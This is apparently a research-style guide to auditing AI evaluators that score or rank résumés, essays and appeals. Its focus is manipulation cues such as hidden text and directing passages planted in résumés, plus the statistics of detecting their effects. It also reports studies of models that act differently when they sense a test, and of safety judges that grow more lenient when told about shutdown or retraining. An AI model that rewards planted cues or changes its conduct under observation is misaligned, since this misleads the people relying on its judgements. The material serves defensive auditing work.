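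Removing a required qualification should lower any judgment of the candidate. Across the 56 combinations of job and model, removing one lowered the average score out of 100 in 48 cases, the five-point rating in 39 and the share of passes in only 18. This comparison slightly favors the score out of 100, because its average nearly always moves one way or the other and could fall by chance in up to half the cases. Still, some large changes did not show up in the pass-or-fail verdicts. When three required qualifications were removed from one software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but shortlisted the résumé every time.

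The checklist was not a reliable substitute. The models noticed missing required qualifications between 26% and 87% of the time, depending on the model.

Comparisons are more sensitive than separate scores, which can be a weakness. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. This reversed about 35% of verdicts when four older open models compared the answers directly, but only 9% when the models scored each answer separately. The researchers didn't include a neutral rewrite as a placebo, so rewriting alone may have caused some of these reversals. In another test, both answers followed their instructions equally well. The models declared a tie in at most 7.3% of direct comparisons, although they were allowed to, but gave both answers the same score at least 84.6% of the time when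 scoring them separately.

The same sensitivity also helps evaluators detect real differences in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), separate scoring produced ties in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, while direct comparison produced them in 3.9%. Direct comparison also raised the effective rate of choosing the better answer from 60.5% to 80.6%. An organisation that switches to separate scores to resist manipulation may therefore lose some ability to tell good candidates apart.

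### The order of the candidates

When forced to choose, Chen and Xiao's models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models on rankings of four and found that the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 places on average, about as much as the largest effect of names in those rankings. They allowed ties throughout, arguing that when an evaluator must put identical applications in order, only position can systematically affect the result.

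Roy and colleagues found the opposite tendency. All four of their models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but the format allowed ties, so this follows only if ties were rare. They also had models rank four candidates, listed in all 24 possible orders, and the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

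If some systems favor the first candidate and others favor the second, no standard correction can work, so the auditor has to run each comparison in both orders. Suppose an evaluator chooses the version with the manipulation cue 80% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. An auditor who always put that version first would report a large effect. The average across both orders is 55%, only five points above an even split, and position shifts the result 25 points in either direction.

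*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a common remedy for order effects. It shows the judge each pair in both orders, keeps the preference if the two verdicts agree, and otherwise picks a winner at random. This is sensible for a developer who needs one answer, but an auditor should keep both verdicts, because the random pick hides how much the order mattered.

Scoring candidates separately also has an order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that models tend to favour scores at particular positions in a marking scheme's list of options. This is less of a problem for an audit because both versions in a matched pair are scored using the same list, which should cancel much of the bias.

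### When one applicant affects another

Auditors who attribute a difference between two applicants' results to the detail they changed have to assume that changing one applicant does not affect the other's result. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. It holds for an AI evaluator that judges each submission in a separate session. It may fail when one employer receives several fictitious applications, and it always fails in a strict ranking, where one candidate can rise only if another falls.

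In *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, Phillips (2019) argues that discrimination audits can change an applicant's competition along with the applicant's name. Most employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment received two résumés with white-sounding names and two with African-American-sounding names. An applicant with a white-sounding name therefore had one rival with a white-sounding name among the other three, while an applicant with an African-American-sounding name had two.

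Phillips's 2017 working paper, an earlier version of the article, expresses the problem in a formula. If a name changes its own applicant's callback rate by $\beta$ and each rival's by $\delta\beta$, the audit measures

$$\beta - \delta\beta$$

Suppose a name lowers its own applicant's chance of a callback by five percentage points. If it also lowers each rival's chance by one point, because the employer thinks less of the whole field, the measured gap is four points. If it instead raises each rival's chance by one point, because a place has opened up, the measured gap is six points.

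Either is plausible, so Phillips checked the data from seven existing experiments. He used details that the original researchers had randomised independently for each applicant, such as the income of the neighbourhood in the address. Making one applicant more attractive also raised the other applicants' callback rate, by 31% as much as it raised that applicant's own (95% interval 13% to 49%). Employers seem to have based their view of the whole applicant pool partly on the individual applicants in it.

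If names spill over in the same proportion, matched audits have understated discrimination, and the published article estimates that correcting for this raises measured discrimination by 30% on average. This estimate depends on the assumption of equal proportions, which is its weak point. In a housing experiment where Phillips could compare the two designs, the gap was 6.7 points with the matched design and 3.1 points with independent assignment. The correction predicts a larger gap with independent assignment, though the observed difference could easily be due to chance. To avoid the problem, Phillips recommends sending each employer one application, or assigning the name on each application independently of the others.

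### One candidate's gain is another's loss

When an AI evaluator ranks candidates for a fixed number of places, a manipulation cue that helps one candidate has a negative spillover on the others. Suppose two equally good candidates compete for one interview, and each has a 50% chance. One adds a manipulation cue, and the chances become 70% and 30%. The difference between them is 40 points, but the manipulator gained only 20 of those points, and the other 20 come from the rival's loss.

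In a larger pool, the result depends on how many candidates manipulate. The next table gives a hypothetical example in which ten equally good candidates compete for one interview, and a candidate who uses the cue is three times as likely to get it as an honest rival.

| Manipulators in the pool | Chance for each manipulator | Chance for each honest candidate | Manipulator's gain over a clean pool | Gap within the pool |
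|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 10% | – | – |
| **1** | 25% | 8.3% | 15 points | 16.7 points |
| **5** | 15% | 5% | 5 points | 10 points |
| **8** | 11.5% | 3.8% | 1.5 points | 7.7 points |
| **10** | 10% | – | 0 | – |

If a share $p$ of equally good candidates manipulates and the number of places is fixed, then

$$\text{gap within the pool} = \frac{\text{gain over a clean pool}}{1-p}$$

An auditor who puts five manipulated résumés and their five placebo versions into one pool will therefore find a gap exactly twice the gain. If only one résumé in ten is manipulated, the gap is just 11% larger than the gain.

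Neither figure measures a particular candidate's incentive to manipulate. If eight of a candidate's nine rivals already manipulate, the candidate has a 3.8% chance of the interview without the cue and a 10.7% chance with it. That 10.7% is barely above the 10% chance each candidate would have if nobody manipulated, but a candidate who abstains is still much worse off.

### Pools of ten

Baxi and colleagues ran this kind of contest with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, neither of which is a current model. The models ranked ten equal candidates for an IT support job and were told not to allow ties. Each candidate's expected place was 5.5, so a manipulator who always came first would gain 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek, a passage of praise raised a candidate by 4.16 places, close to that limit. The other nine candidates must have lost about 0.46 places on average, because the ranks always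 add up to the same total.

The ban on ties may explain part of this. A model that has to put ten equal candidates in strict order must rely on some difference between them, such as one sentence of praise. Baxi and colleagues didn't repeat the test with ties allowed, but they did use unequal pools, in which half of the applicants had ten years' experience and half had five.

Averaged over both groups, the gain from praise with DeepSeek fell to 2.25 places in the unequal pools. But a passage that directed the model's decision gained 4.23 places on average, slightly more than the 4.09 it gained among equal candidates. Baxi and colleagues conclude that manipulation is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. This holds for praise with both models and for the directing passage with GPT-4o-mini, but not for the directing passage with DeepSeek.

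In DeepSeek's rankings, the directing passage raised less experienced candidates by 6.50 places and more experienced ones by 1.96. Most of this difference arises because the less experienced candidates had more room to rise. If the model would otherwise have ranked by experience, they would start in eighth place on average and could gain seven places by moving to first, while the more experienced candidates would start in third and could gain only two. Under that assumption, the passage took almost anyone who used it close to first place.

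Baxi and colleagues measured gains against a pool with no manipulation, so part of the collapse they found when most candidates manipulate follows from arithmetic. If $m$ of ten equal candidates manipulate and take the top $m$ places, they gain an average of $(10-m)/2$ places. That is 4.5 places when one candidate manipulates, one place when eight do, and zero when all ten do.

DeepSeek also seems to have largely stopped rewarding the passage once most résumés contained it. With DeepSeek, the success rate, the share of rounds in which a manipulator moved up at all, approached zero when around eight candidates manipulated. If the two honest candidates had always dropped to the bottom, about two-thirds of the eight manipulators would still have moved up. The honest candidates' ranks would help to confirm that the model had stopped rewarding the passage, but the researchers did not analyse them.

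### Single submissions or pools

The auditor should copy the way the organisation uses the evaluator. If the evaluator scores each submission in its own session, the auditor should test single submissions in matched pairs, so that one applicant's submission can't affect another's score. Applicants may still compete later, such as when an employer interviews the ten highest scorers. The auditor can estimate how manipulation would affect that ranking without running more tests, by putting the manipulated version's score into a list of other candidates' placebo scores and seeing how far the candidate rises and whom they displace.

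If the evaluator reads several submissions together, testing them one at a time may miss effects that appear only when it can compare them, so the auditor should also test pools of candidates. The cleanest design runs the same pool twice in the same order and changes only one résumé, which contains the manipulation cue in one run and the placebo cue in the same place in the other. The auditor then compares that candidate's two results with each other, rather than with its rivals' results. Repeating this with different candidates, in different positions, and in pools of evenly and unevenly matched candidates shows where the evaluator is vulnerable. The auditor should allow ties only if the real system does. Uncertainty should be calculated with each pool as one unit, because the candidates' ranks within a pool are not independent.

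One manipulator per pool is the natural starting point. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of real résumés. If manipulators are spread at random at that rate, about 96% of ten-candidate pools with any manipulators have only one.

The auditor can test what would happen if manipulation spread by randomly assigning each pool a share of manipulators, such as 10%, 50% or 80%, and then randomly choosing which candidates get the cue. The rest get the placebo, and their results show the harm to honest applicants. That harm is hard to detect with a single manipulator because it is spread over everyone else. In the example, each honest candidate lost only 1.7 points. A pool in which everyone manipulates can't show an average gain in rank, but if the candidates differ in quality, it can show whether the evaluator still ranks the better ones first.

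## How many pairs an audit needs

An audit with too few pairs will probably miss a real effect, and readers may take the result as evidence that the evaluator resists manipulation. An audit's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, so even a well-planned audit misses a real effect one time in five.

### Why discordant pairs matter

When both versions of a submission pass, or both fail, the pair gives no sign of whether the cue helps or hurts. The number of pairs an audit needs therefore depends on how many will be discordant and how unevenly they will split. Let $s$ be the share of pairs that are discordant, and let $d$ be the manipulation effect, which is the share that pass only with the cue minus the share that pass only without it. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics package, uses a 1987 formula by R. J. Connor:

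$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{s} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{s-d^2}}{d}\right)^2$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. In the 800-pair example, 6% of pairs passed only with the cue and 3% only without it, so $s$ is 0.09 and $d$ is 0.03:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.300 + 0.84 \times 0.298}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

That audit was just large enough. If the auditor had instead sent unrelated submissions with and without the cue, at pass rates of 33% and 30%, the same power would have required about 3,760 submissions in each arm, nearly five times as many.

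Because $d^2$ is usually tiny, the formula is close to $7.85\,s/d^2$. Doubling the share of discordant pairs doubles the number needed, and halving the effect quadruples it. When the same auditor compared the cue with a placebo, 5% of pairs were discordant in one direction and 4% in the other. Detecting a one-point effect like this would take about 7,060 pairs. With 800 pairs, an audit would detect it only about 16% of the time, so the failure to find an effect was almost no evidence that the cue was harmless.

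For an evaluator that gives scores, the equivalent rule is $7.85\,(\sigma_d/d)^2$ pairs, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and $d$ is the smallest change in score the auditor wants to detect.

### When pairing helps little

Pairing reduces the number of submissions an audit needs because two versions of the same base item tend to get the same verdict. In an example from Stata's manual with 100 pairs and success rates of 53% and 43%, power is 35% when the correlation between the two outcomes is 0.2 and 87% when it is 0.8. The correlation in the 800-pair example is about 0.79.

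Employers are less predictable. In *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) warned that power depends on how often an employer treats both applicants alike, which researchers can rarely know in advance. In a later chapter of the book Gaddis edited, they calculated that detecting a five-point gap with 90% power takes 603 pairs if employers treat both applicants alike 85% of the time, 1,035 at 75% and 2,305 at 55%. An unpaired study would never need more than 2,100 applications per group, so at 55% agreement a paired study needs more applications than an unpaired one. They found that unpaired designs always need fewer applications when agreement is below half, and sometimes when it is above half.

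The exact dividing line is the share of discordant pairs that would arise if the two verdicts were unrelated. At pass rates of 33% and 30%, that share is

$$0.33 \times 0.70 + 0.67 \times 0.30 \approx 0.43$$

and pairing helps if fewer than 43% of pairs are discordant. At pass rates of 10% and 5% the share is only 14%, so even 85% agreement would not be enough.

Their own audit was too small to reliably detect the gap it found. They sent two testers of the same race to each of 300 employers, and one of the two disclosed a misdemeanour arrest. Employers called back only the tester with the clean record in 13% of cases and only the other in 9%. By Connor's formula, detecting a four-point gap with that much discordance would take about 1,080 employers. With 300, the chance of detecting it was about 31%. Pairing still helped, because an unpaired study would have needed about 2,100 applications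 per group.

Vuolo and colleagues point out that an unpaired design is also less likely to make employers suspicious. Suspicion is not a concern when an AI evaluator reads each version in a separate session, and the evaluator will rarely give unrelated verdicts on two nearly identical texts, so pairing is almost always the better choice. They also advise running a small pilot and calculating the sample size for a high and a low estimate of discordance, which is easier with an AI evaluator than with employers.

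### Cheap calls and scarce base items

An auditor can buy thousands of calls to a model for a few dollars, but realistic essays or résumés take more effort to collect. It is tempting to make up the numbers by running each item many times. The design effect, a formula from survey sampling, shows how much this inflates the apparent sample:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per item and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same item. If an auditor runs 50 items 20 times each and the correlation is 0.8, the design effect is 16.2. The 1,000 results carry as much information as about 62 independent observations ($1{,}000/16.2$).

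| Base items | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| **50** | 5 | 250 | 60 |
| **50** | 20 | 1,000 | 62 |
| **50** | 1,000 | 50,000 | 62 |
| **200** | 5 | 1,000 | 238 |
| **1,000** | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 50 items, no number of runs can take the auditor past $50/0.8$, or 62.5.

In a paired audit, one run means judging both versions once, and $\rho$ is the correlation between repeated measurements of the cue's effect on the same item. It may be much lower than the correlation between raw scores, because subtracting one version's score from the other's removes the effect of the item's quality. If a cue adds about the same amount to every essay, $\rho$ is close to zero and a repeat is nearly as useful as a new essay. If the cue works on some essays and not on others, $\rho$ is high and only new essays help much. A pilot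 with a few runs of each pair will give a rough estimate of $\rho$.

### Calls, items, wordings and versions

Repeating a call reduces only the random variation between identical calls. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured how much this contributes to the variation in essay scores. It used 110,571 calls on 2,377 essays, and in the Portuguese part 12 models scored 977 essays three times each. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% of the variation, differences in the models' general harshness for 16.7%, and the models' disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%. Differences between repeated scores of the same essay by the same model accounted for only 7.8%, and at least 38% of that came from the temperature setting the researcher had chosen. These shares are for raw scores, so they could be different for a cue's effect.

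Wording is another source of variation. When the study paraphrased its marking instructions, the order of the models from lenient to harsh barely changed in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed a good deal in English (0.56). Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that standard confidence intervals leave out this kind of variation, and that the problem gets worse with more data. If an auditor tests 1,000 essays with one wording of a cue, the interval narrows around the result for that wording, which may be some way from the result for wordings in general.

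All five changes of model version in the essay study shifted the average score, by between 19 and 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The study calculated that scoring 20 essays three times each under both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. An auditor can score a similar fixed set at the start and end of an audit to check whether the provider has changed the model in between.

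A change in the evaluator's susceptibility to manipulation is harder to detect than a change in its harshness, because the auditor has to estimate the manipulation effect under each version and compare two uncertain estimates. If 9% of pairs are discordant under each version and the errors are independent, detecting a three-point change in the effect takes about 1,570 pairs per version, twice as many as detecting a three-point effect within one version.

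### An audit of 52,988 requests

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) made 52,988 requests but never got to their original question, which was whether a model could tell from a partly finished solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They had set in advance how consistent the model had to be, and it fell short twice. They describe the requests as "audit volume, not sample size", because the main results rest on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

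In the first test, the model's probability for a given solution typically moved by less than 0.01 when the researchers asked again. But its ranking of four solutions to the same problem was unstable, with a median rank correlation of 0.40 when 0.90 was required. In about 84% of problems the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank, and the two closest probabilities typically differed by less than a billionth. The researchers simulated a design with 500 samples per measurement, or 748,000 calls, and it failed in all 500 simulations. Averaging reduces noise, but it cannot create a difference between solutions that the model rates as equal. A manipulation audit has the same problem if all its base items are far from the pass mark.

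In the second test, they sent 100 requests, each asking for a ranking of ten candidates, and sent the same 100 requests again the next day. Only 78 came back with the same ranking, and the test required 99. Nearly all the disagreement was ordinary variation between identical calls rather than an overnight change to the model. When they repeated the requests several times within a day and across days, agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days. Three other providers' models showed similar variation.

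The result also depended heavily on the measure. In the original 100 repeats, the full ranking matched 78% of the time, the top candidate 95% of the time, and the order of any two candidates 98.6% of the time. An auditor who chose among these measures after seeing the results could call the evaluator unreliable or almost perfectly stable. The auditor should therefore choose the measure in advance, to match the decision the organisation makes. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that neither of their targets was reachable.

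An evaluator can be consistent and still judge badly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges with about 541,000 judgments. Two judges already in commercial use scored above 0.95 for consistency on repeated questions but were severely biased towards answers in a particular position. An evaluator could reward a manipulation cue just as consistently.

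### Testing many cues and models

An auditor who tests ten cues on four models makes 40 comparisons. At the 5% level, about two will look significant even if no cue works, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% if the tests are independent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each comparison then has to be significant at the 0.125% level, which raises the number of pairs it needs from 780 to about 1,650.

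This is stricter than necessary when the cues share the same base items, because their results tend to rise and fall together. A permutation test accounts for this. The auditor randomly swaps which version in each pair counts as manipulated, recalculates all 40 effects and records the largest. After thousands of repetitions, the auditor knows how large the largest effect is likely to be when no cue has an effect, and treats an observed effect as real only if it is larger than 95% of those maximums.

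*LLM Judges as Raters* used this kind of test to check whether correcting for harshness would change which models agreed best with human markers. Of 66 pairs of models, 16 appeared to swap places. With that many comparisons, a reversal had to exceed 0.107 on the study's scale of agreement to be distinguished from chance. The largest was 0.029, so none of the 16 was convincing. But the study could also have missed a real reversal of, say, 0.08.

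An auditor who cannot run 1,650 pairs for every combination can screen all the cues on a smaller set and then test the most promising few on new base items. In the second stage, the auditor needs to correct for multiple comparisons only across the cues tested there.

### Showing that a cue has no effect

A non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent. To support that claim, the auditor can use an equivalence test. Before collecting data, the auditor chooses the largest effect that would be too small to matter, such as two percentage points. The auditor then calculates a 90% confidence interval and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

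In the placebo comparison with 800 pairs, the estimated effect was one point, with a 90% interval from about −0.7 to 2.7. This supports the claim that the effect is smaller than three points, but not that it is smaller than two. If the cue has no effect and 9% of pairs are discordant, the auditor needs about 1,930 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than two points. If only gains for the manipulator matter, a one-sided test needs about 1,390.

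The essay study, for example, predicted that new versions of a model would change in harshness but agree with human markers as well as before, to within 0.02 on its scale of agreement. When Llama 4 replaced Llama 3.3, the 90% interval for the change in agreement ran from −0.013 to +0.030. The interval included zero, so there was no clear evidence of a change, but it also extended beyond 0.02, so the result did not establish that agreement had stayed within the predicted margin.

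A claim that an evaluator resists every cue on a list is even harder to support, because the evaluator has to pass an equivalence test for each cue. With ten independent tests at 80% power each, a completely resistant evaluator would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Each test would need about 98% power to raise that chance to 80%.

### Planted effects

Statistical power calculations assume that the rest of the audit works. A null result could also come from software that strips out the cue, a coding error that mixes up the two versions, or an evaluator that gives nearly everything the same score. Auditors can help rule out these problems by inserting a difference of known size, called a planted effect.

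An auditor can plant a difference in some of the pairs, such as the extra qualification used to interpret ties. The auditor then mixes these pairs with the rest and gives the analysis to someone who doesn't know which pairs have the planted difference. The difference should be modest, because an evaluator that detects a missing degree could still miss anything subtler.

An auditor knows how much the résumé changed but not how much the verdict ought to change. Zhu and Zhang had this problem when they planted errors of known size in arithmetic solutions. The model rated wrong solutions below right ones at every size of error, but the gap depended on the type of error, and larger errors did not reliably produce larger gaps. An auditor should therefore plant several kinds of change and not use one kind as the standard for measuring another.

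The other way is to plant the effect in the recorded verdicts. The auditor runs the placebo versions twice, changes 3% of the second set of verdicts from fail to pass, and checks whether the analysis finds a three-point effect. This does not test the evaluator or the software that feeds it, but the size of the effect is exact, and the auditor can repeat the check thousands of times, changing different verdicts each time. An audit designed for 80% power to detect an effect of that size should find it in about 80% of the repetitions, so a single miss does not show that the analysis is faulty.

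### Rare but severe failures

Some failures matter even if they are rare. Suppose a cue leads an evaluator to pass an empty exam answer once in 1,000 attempts. This would raise the average pass rate by only 0.1 percentage points, and if 9% of pairs were discordant, the auditor would need about 700,000 pairs to detect it.

It is far more efficient to use submissions that should never pass, such as empty or off-topic answers. Once the auditor has checked that the placebo versions fail, any pass with the cue counts as a failure of the evaluator, and the auditor can simply count them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

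$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials with no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1%. Zhu and Zhang ran 500 simulations without a pass, so by the same rule the chance of passing is below 0.6%. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the limit from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

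Whether a bound is low enough depends on how many people might use the cue. A rate of 0.1% would still let through 100 of every 100,000 manipulated submissions. The bound applies only to the cues and the kind of submission that the auditor tested.

The trials have to be independent, so repeated calls on the same essay can't replace new essays. If an auditor runs 50 hopeless essays 20 times each and sees no failures, the failure rate for those 50 essays is probably below 0.3%. But with only 50 essays sampled, the auditor could have missed a kind of essay that makes the evaluator fail every time and accounts for as much as 6% of the total. To bring that figure below 1%, the auditor needs about 300 different essays, however many times the evaluator reads each one.

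## Whether the evaluator recognises the test

More pairs make an audit more precise, but they don't help if the evaluator treats the auditor's submissions differently from real ones. Critics of correspondence audits have long worried about this. The applicants are invented, their résumés may not look like the ones employers usually receive, and an employer who gets two similar applications in one week may wonder why.

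### What employers notice

Artificial résumés can look wrong in small ways. Lahey and Beasley point out that a résumé that follows advice from ten or twenty years ago suggests an applicant who hasn't kept up with the times. To avoid this, researchers often borrow material from online résumé banks, but the government-run bank that many American studies used in the early 2000s was full of typing errors.

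Sending both versions to the same employer saves money and shows directly how that employer treats each, but it makes the employer more likely to compare them. Lahey and Beasley expect the comparison to reduce measured discrimination even when the employer suspects nothing, because people are less likely to act on an unconscious preference when the two candidates are side by side. The size of the pool matters too, since four strong résumés could distort a pool of twenty but will make little difference among hundreds.

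Some employers suspect that they are being tested. In the winter of 2010–11, a researcher studying discrimination against lesbians began by sending three applications each to firms in Berlin, with different names, photographs and layouts. Two of the first 100 firms noticed, and one asked whether it was being tested. German employers had reason to be alert because the press had covered a similar study and some people were applying for jobs only to sue for discrimination. The researcher then switched to one application per firm. When she pooled the data from both phases, single lesbians seemed to have a ten-point advantage over single heterosexual women, but the advantage vanished once she allowed for the firms that had received several applications.

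Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021), in *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, describe a similar problem in mortgage lending. They sent each of 118 American loan officers one email a week for four weeks, two from same-sex couples and two from different-sex couples, in random order. In the first week the officers answered 71% of the different-sex couples and 43% of the same-sex couples. By the third week the gap had shrunk from 28 points to 12, and in the fourth it reversed, with replies to 26% of the different-sex couples and 43% of the same-sex couples. The estimated gap was 11.4 points over all four weeks, but 27.2 points when the researchers kept only the first two weeks and dropped any second email from a same-sex couple.

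Balfe and colleagues infer from the change in loan officers' behaviour that the officers had discovered the experiment. No officer told them so, and the officers may just have tired of similar enquiries. Either way, an auditor who relied on the full sample would have missed more than half of the discrimination.

The safest remedy is to send each employer only one application, which also avoids the spillovers between applicants that Phillips found. For a study that has already used pairs, Phillips suggests adding an unpaired sub-sample to bound the error from spillovers. This sub-sample could also help to reveal detection. Another option is to drop the disguise, as in an experiment that Kessler (2019) describes. Employers knew the résumés were invented, but had a reason to rate them honestly because the researchers used the ratings to match the employers with real job-seekers. An AI evaluator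 has no vacancy to fill, so an auditor can't offer it the same incentive.

### Equal shares for identical appeals

An AI evaluator that reads each version in its own session can't notice a duplicate, but many audits show it several applications at once. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) studied what difference this makes, using 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. Fourteen models rated the appeals from 1 to 5, ranked them by priority, or divided $10,000 among them.

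Some bundles were transparent, containing the same appeal under names that suggested different races or genders. Others were disguised, with a different story for each name. Lukk balanced the disguised bundles so that no group got the better stories overall.

When the models rated appeals one at a time, they slightly favoured minority claimants, by 0.09 points for Black claimants. When they ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places behind white ones and showed no clear difference for Black claimants. How they allocated money depended heavily on whether the test was disguised. The median model split the money equally in every transparent bundle that varied race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121, and the gender gap from $25 to $102.

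Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may infer that they are being tested and behave accordingly. They may react to a kind of prompt that is familiar from bias tests in their training data, without working out its purpose. Or equal shares may be the right answer when appeals differ only in a name, although that principle should also prevent a gap in the disguised bundles.

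The larger gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. The amounts in disguised bundles vary with the story, and because the gaps are averages of absolute differences, which can't be negative, that variation would produce some gap for every model even if none were biased. Equal splits don't have this variation. To measure how much of the $121 is noise, an auditor would need disguised bundles in which all the names came from one group.

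### A second test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran included bundles of that kind when they tested whether Lukk's reversal between rating and ranking extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, two with open weights (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three without (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). In each field they put 40 names on each of 12 applications. The models rated the applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four.

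The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons (four groups, three fields and three formats) was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants, about half the difference that Lukk found, so the models may slightly favour Black applicants when they rate applications one at a time.

The first ranking results were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of 0.067 places, the largest that Lukk had found. The researchers therefore added 12,000 ranked applications in hiring, and the combined data ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. They decided on this extension after seeing the first estimate, so it is less convincing than a planned test. They could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they could easily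 have missed a penalty of the size in dispute there.

They also planted disparities in the triage rankings. The analysis recovered those of 0.25 and 0.50 as 0.19 and 0.48, but could not distinguish those of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero, so the method works for large effects but not for the small ones at issue. When the researchers gave Lukk's own appeals to the same five models, both original effects pointed in the same direction, though each could be due to chance. Something about the appeals may therefore produce the reversal. The rule on ties may also contribute. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties while Lukk asked for an order, and forced choices had magnified small preferences in Chen and Xiao's experiment.

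The next table shows how the models treated each kind of bundle and how often they later called it a test of fairness or bias.

| Bundle of four applications | Tied | Called a fairness test when offered that option | Called a fairness test in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same application, names of different races** | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| **Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood** | 100% | 100% | 89% |
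| **Different applications, names of different races** | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| **Different applications, names from one group** | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models treated applications that differed only in a hobby exactly as they treated applications that differed only in race, so the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference. The models may have recognised a test or simply given equal ranks to identical applications because the instructions allowed it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because every bundle with identical content also looked like a test.

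The hobby bundles also weaken one of Lukk's arguments. Lukk concludes that equal splitting is specific to race and gender because models rarely split the money equally when appeals differed in the cause of the person's need. But unlike a hobby, the cause of someone's need might be a reason to give more or less.

The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured. A mistake in the audit also produced an apparent effect of race. When the researchers reworded the instructions for a smaller set of hiring applications, one wording seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points. But the schedule for assigning names had put Black names on weaker applications in this set. Under the original wording, these averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for applications with white names. When both groups had the same applications, the difference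 was about 0.01 points. An auditor who re-tests a subset of the pairs should check that the subset is still balanced.

### Instructions that change the verdict

Vohra and Ravikiran's instructions were very short, unlike an employer's, and this can affect how much bias a model shows. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several models, all now old, to screen candidates, and always warned them against bias. The models showed little bias when the instructions were simple. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

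The extra detail may have made the task look less like a test. Another possible explanation is that an instruction to accept only the top 10% raises the pass mark, which can change the gap in interview rates even if the model's rating of each candidate stays the same. Either explanation is a reason for auditors to use the organisation's own instructions.

Some instructions tell the evaluator what its verdict will lead to. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open-weight models judge whether 1,520 fixed responses from AI systems were safe. The judges saw each response under four prompts. One was neutral, one said low scores would lead to retraining, one said low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, and one said high scores would lead to wide deployment.

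Across 18,240 judgments, the judges became slightly more lenient when the prompt mentioned consequences. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points in the share of responses judged unsafe, but the falls in their detailed results for the two safety benchmarks average about 1.6 points. The share fell in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, prompt, benchmark and type of response, rose in 16 and stayed the same in ten. The fall they emphasise, from 33.1% to 23.3% for one judge on borderline responses, came after the promise of deployment, which they had expected to make judges stricter.

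Verdicts tended to shift in the same direction with all three notes, whatever threat or promise each contained. A placebo is as useful for testing instructions as it is for testing submissions, but the experiment had no neutral note of similar length, so any added text might have had this effect.

Telling a model that it is being tested can have a larger effect. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, sent harmful and harmless requests to four open-weight models in six languages. A note announcing a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points, and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. Refusals of harmful requests rose by only 2.5 points when the note said that responses were logged to improve the service, but by 7.1 when it said that a safety team would review the logs. Most of the change therefore came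 from the suggestion of a safety check, not from monitoring alone. These models were answering requests, not judging submissions, so the figures don't show how much such notes would change an AI evaluator's judgements.

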